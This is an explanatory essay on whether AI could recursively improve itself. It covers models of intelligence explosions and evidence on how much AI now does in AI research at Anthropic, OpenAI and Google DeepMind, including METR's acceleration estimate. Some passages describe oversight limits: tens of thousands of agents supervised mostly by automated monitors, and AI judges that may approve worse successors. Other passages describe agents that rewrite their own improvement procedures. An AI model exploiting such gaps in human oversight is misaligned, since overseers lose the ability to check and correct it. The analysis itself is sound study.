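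Software could still improve rapidly for a while if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eventually r must fall to zero, because a fixed set of computers can do only so much, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the first AI able to automate the research. The largest training runs already used close to 100 times as much computation as they estimate a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that software has room to improve.

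Doublings of software may not lead to superintelligence, because each may only let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, none of them more intelligent than before. Eth and Davidson also count gains in ability, but they convert them into the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful. A thousandfold increase on this measure could therefore mean a thousand times as many researchers at about the human level. Chalmers thinks speed and numbers might be nearly enough anyway. He estimates that a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

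### How long each generation takes

In some models of self-improvement, ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The idea is older than Eth and Davidson's model. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued for what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. All the later doublings fit within four years of the start. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would eventually stop this.

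Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this kind of growth depends on the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Ability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes a year, a decade has only ten generations, and ability is still finite at the end of it no matter how quickly the gains grow.

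In the earlier example, with k = 1.1 and one generation a year, ability reaches about 1.4 million after a century, which is enormous but finite. With k = 1, each generation adds 10, so the gains don't grow. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and ability has no limit. With k = 0.9, shorter generations would only bring ability to its ceiling of 200 sooner.

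Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In many models, ability improves at a rate proportional to ability raised to some power, and any power above 1 produces infinite growth by a fixed date. If the rate is instead proportional to ability multiplied by its logarithm, a case those models leave out, ability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date.

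Training a large model takes months, so the generation time is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But developers would have to use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, leaving less to improve the next model. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion more than prevent it. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

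Crossing the gap doesn't require infinite ability. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes ability will really become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before the date when the model predicts it. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, but only after the population had risen from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Likewise, a chain of AI designers could produce a superintelligence before its progress slowed, even if it slowed long before the predicted date.

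### Who takes the early steps

All these models start with a capable designer. Chalmers's first creator, AI₀, can be a group of people, and Eth and Davidson's feedback loop begins only when AI can do every task in AI research. Until then, human researchers do the work, which is why Epoch could estimate r from it.

Suppose a system in the earlier example needs an ability of 100 before it can improve on itself, and a mouse-level system has an ability of 1. No value of k can start a series from the mouse-level system, because there is no first gain to multiply. But if engineers build a system at 1, then one at 30 and then one at 100, the last can make further improvements itself, even though the earlier ones couldn't design anything.

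The change can also be gradual. A system that is too weak to design a successor can still write some of the code or run some of the tests, while the people using it do what it can't. The engineers and their tools design the successor together, and their combined ability may be above the threshold even when the AI's own ability is far below it.

If people can improve AI until it passes the threshold, a mouse-level system never has to improve AI by itself. The sceptic would have to argue that human engineers will run out of improvements before AI reaches that point. Whether they will depends on how hard AI research is for people and how much their AI systems can already help.

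## How much of their successors' design AI systems now do

AI companies already use each generation of models to help build the next. Anthropic says that people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023. Then they asked chatbots for short pieces and pasted them in, and by 2026 they were handing over hours of work at a time to *agents*, AI systems that can run code and use other software on their own. Anthropic says it does not yet have an AI that can design and develop its own successor.

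AI systems could contribute to their successors' design in many ways, from writing code and running experiments to deciding which experiments are worth running and judging the results.

### Programs that search for better code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs by trial and selection. The user describes a problem and supplies a starting program, usually a crude one, and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model repeatedly modifies some of the better programs in a population. The evaluator then scores the new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, but the system also preserves some variety in features such as length so that the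 search doesn't concentrate on one approach.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among the problems AlphaEvolve has worked on. AlphaEvolve has also worked on kernels, the small programs that multiply matrices in a neural network. One of these kernels was used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An AI system had therefore helped to train its own successor, though the saving was small. The language model that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout the search.

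People had to define the problem, and this can take longer than expected. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts did many months of research to develop an evaluator with the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often couldn't state these in advance because they learned what they had left out only when they saw early results.

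The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar search to its own code. Each of its coding agents is a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own software, and tests the result on programming problems. The archive keeps many different agents instead of only the best one, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be the ancestor of a very good one (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025).

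The paper reports that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files. Both tests use ordinary programming problems, so they measure design ability only indirectly. The researchers assume that an agent that is better at repairing other people's software will also be better at rewriting its own, which is plausible because an agent's software is ordinary code.

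As in the Self-Taught Optimizer, the language model never changed. The agents also could not change the researchers' rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which agent to modify next. Later systems have relaxed this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. These systems improve the software around a language model, but somebody else still has to train the model.

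### What the companies count

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic measures the share by counting the lines in production that its records attribute to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than 20%.

The share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the design it does. If an engineer spends a morning working out what to build and Claude then writes a thousand lines in ten minutes, Claude has written all the code for the engineer's design. Anthropic reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck.

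Some of the work would probably never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they were maintenance, and a company could do a great deal of maintenance without getting closer to a more capable model.

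In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure meant to cover all of its AI research and development. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, while more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

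Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. The percentage also depends on how one weighs the tasks. If building the next model takes a hundred bug fixes and one decision about its structure, and every task counts equally, an AI that fixed all the bugs did 99% of the work, even though the decision may matter more to the model than all the fixes together.

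"Supervises" is also a vague term. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, far more than its staff could watch. Automatic monitors check every action for signs of danger. One system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and only about 50 of them reach a person. The researchers presumably look at what an agent produces, but they have to rely on other software to check most of the steps that led to it.

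OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This figure counts running time, so a day spent on a failed approach adds as much as a day spent on a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

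OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. That is reasonable for getting a reliable success rate, but it probably removes many of the tasks in which judging the result is the hard part.

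The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Companies can choose among many measures, and measures of activity, such as code written or hours run, can rise steeply while success at research barely changes.

### Running an experiment and choosing one

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

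This is the clearest example of an AI outdoing people at a piece of AI engineering, but Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers had already worked hard on the code that trained Gemini, and AlphaEvolve cut the training time by only 1%. The 52-fold and 1% figures come from different systems a year apart, so they don't show how much time Mythos Preview would have saved on Gemini, but a 52-fold speed-up is unlikely on code that is already well tuned.

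In a second experiment, agents took on a whole research problem, which was to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Any designer whose successor is more capable than itself faces the same problem. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing.

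The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. They worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did. Anthropic's staff had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. This last result matters most for designing a successor, because a method that works only on small models would not improve it.

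Both tests came with a score, which much of research lacks, so Anthropic tried to measure judgement separately. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions with Claude at which the researcher took a wrong turn. It gave various models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, decided whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

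In all these cases the researcher had chosen poorly, which left plenty of room for improvement. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model's usefulness as a guide therefore depends on how often researchers choose poorly. If they did so at one decision in ten, a model with these scores would make the better suggestion about 24% of the time, and researchers who always followed its advice would usually do worse than if they had ignored it. A model can still be worth consulting if the researcher can tell good advice from bad.

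The most relevant outside test is smaller. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions that human researchers had worked on for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with an OpenAI model produced much the same result.

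Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be hard on a rival attempt at their own question, though they also know that question better than almost anyone. The agents in Anthropic's experiment could check their progress against a numerical score as often as they liked, whereas these agents had to produce something that would satisfy an expert. This limited evidence suggests that AI systems can do the work of a research project well before they can be relied on to produce a result worth publishing.

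### Whether progress has become faster

A company could automate much of its work and still improve its models no faster if the remaining work was the bottleneck. The most direct evidence about this comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

In early 2025, AI made software developers 19% slower at their tasks in METR's experiments. A February update (METR, 2026) covers a later study, in which AI seemed to cut the time needed by 18% for some of the same developers and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were also compatible with no effect. METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, and that its figures may be too low because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were less likely to be in the experiment. Some developers claimed very large gains, but METR had found earlier that such claims can be quite unreliable.

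Anthropic has relied partly on claims of this kind. In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and recommended a larger sample and better questions. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research and development in key areas.

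METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The pace has doubled if the index rises twice as many points per year as it used to.

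The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report:

| What the estimate covers | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those unreleased models | 1.7 times |
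| Anthropic's models, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the fourth row. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how fast the models are improving at other tasks. It combines many different abilities into a single scale, so a different choice of tests could give a different rate.

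METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version of that report, the company's central estimate was just below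 two, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. Whether the pace has "doubled" is therefore partly a matter of rounding. The measured acceleration is large either way, and larger than some informed people expected. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on Slack in October, employees who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

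Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust the judgement of a few people, who say that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

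### Whether the loop sustains itself

A faster pace doesn't show that the process could continue on its own. Suppose a company used to produce a new model every year and now produces one every six months, and each model still improves on the last by the same amount. The pace has doubled, but the gain ratio, k, is 1. Progress will stay at the new speed unless the better models shorten the next generation again or make the next gain larger.

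METR found that the growth of training compute had not accelerated, but Anthropic was still adding computing power, and its researchers were still directing the work. The Forethought model discussed earlier describes a different case, in which the hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research. No company has run its research under those conditions.

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's assessment two months later reported faster progress than many people had assumed. The two assessments are compatible, because an AI that does most of the labour under human direction can double a company's pace and still come to a halt without that direction.

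Thezvi draws a bolder conclusion from the same report, writing that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI needs no help from people, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as quickly as it took over the earlier parts. It might, but AI took over coding and running experiments first partly because they come with tests an agent can use to check whether it has succeeded, and most of the remaining work lacks such tests.

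METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It says it has little confidence in this conclusion, and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The current evidence counts somewhat against the view that the gains will run out, since gains at Anthropic have recently sped up and nobody has yet identified when they will begin to shrink for good.

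### A component, a project and a successor

Improving one component of an AI system, carrying out a research project, and producing a better successor without people are separate achievements. Only the last would be full recursive self-improvement.

AI systems now regularly improve components, but a large gain in one part can be a small gain overall. The Gemini kernel was 23% faster and saved 1% of the training time, which suggests that it had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it run instantly, training would have been only about 5% shorter. To speed up training a lot, an AI has to find many such improvements, or look beyond the component it was given and find a better way to train.

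An agent doing a research project has to connect many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Agents have managed this when people had already chosen the question and a way to score the answer. People at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant in their own projects, though METR wrote that there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

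To produce a successor on its own, an AI would have to decide what was wrong with the current model, choose which ideas were worth an expensive training run, carry out the run, and judge whether the new model was better. Level 5 on Epoch AI's scale requires roughly this, and Anthropic found no area of its research at that level. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write.

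Anthropic argues that Claude could contribute a great deal to AI research even if it never learned to choose problems well. In its view, breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that, so people could concentrate on choosing problems and direct far more work than before.

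This is a good argument that AI will keep speeding up research. It also weakens Ted Chiang's objection that a century of competent programming might not produce a breakthrough, since much of the progress may not need one. But the argument is about people and AI designing the successor together, and it leaves open whether an AI without people would use its computing power on the right experiments. The next-step test gives some reason to doubt it, because the models still did worse than researchers who had chosen well.

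Deciding whether the successor is better may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Several of the measurements above already depend on one copy of Claude judging the work of another, and a judge that shares the designer's blind spots can approve a change that makes the next model worse. For now, people provide a partial check through benchmarks, outside evaluations and customer complaints. No company has reported a generation that an AI designed without that help, so there is no first gain from which to start calculating k for AI designers working alone.
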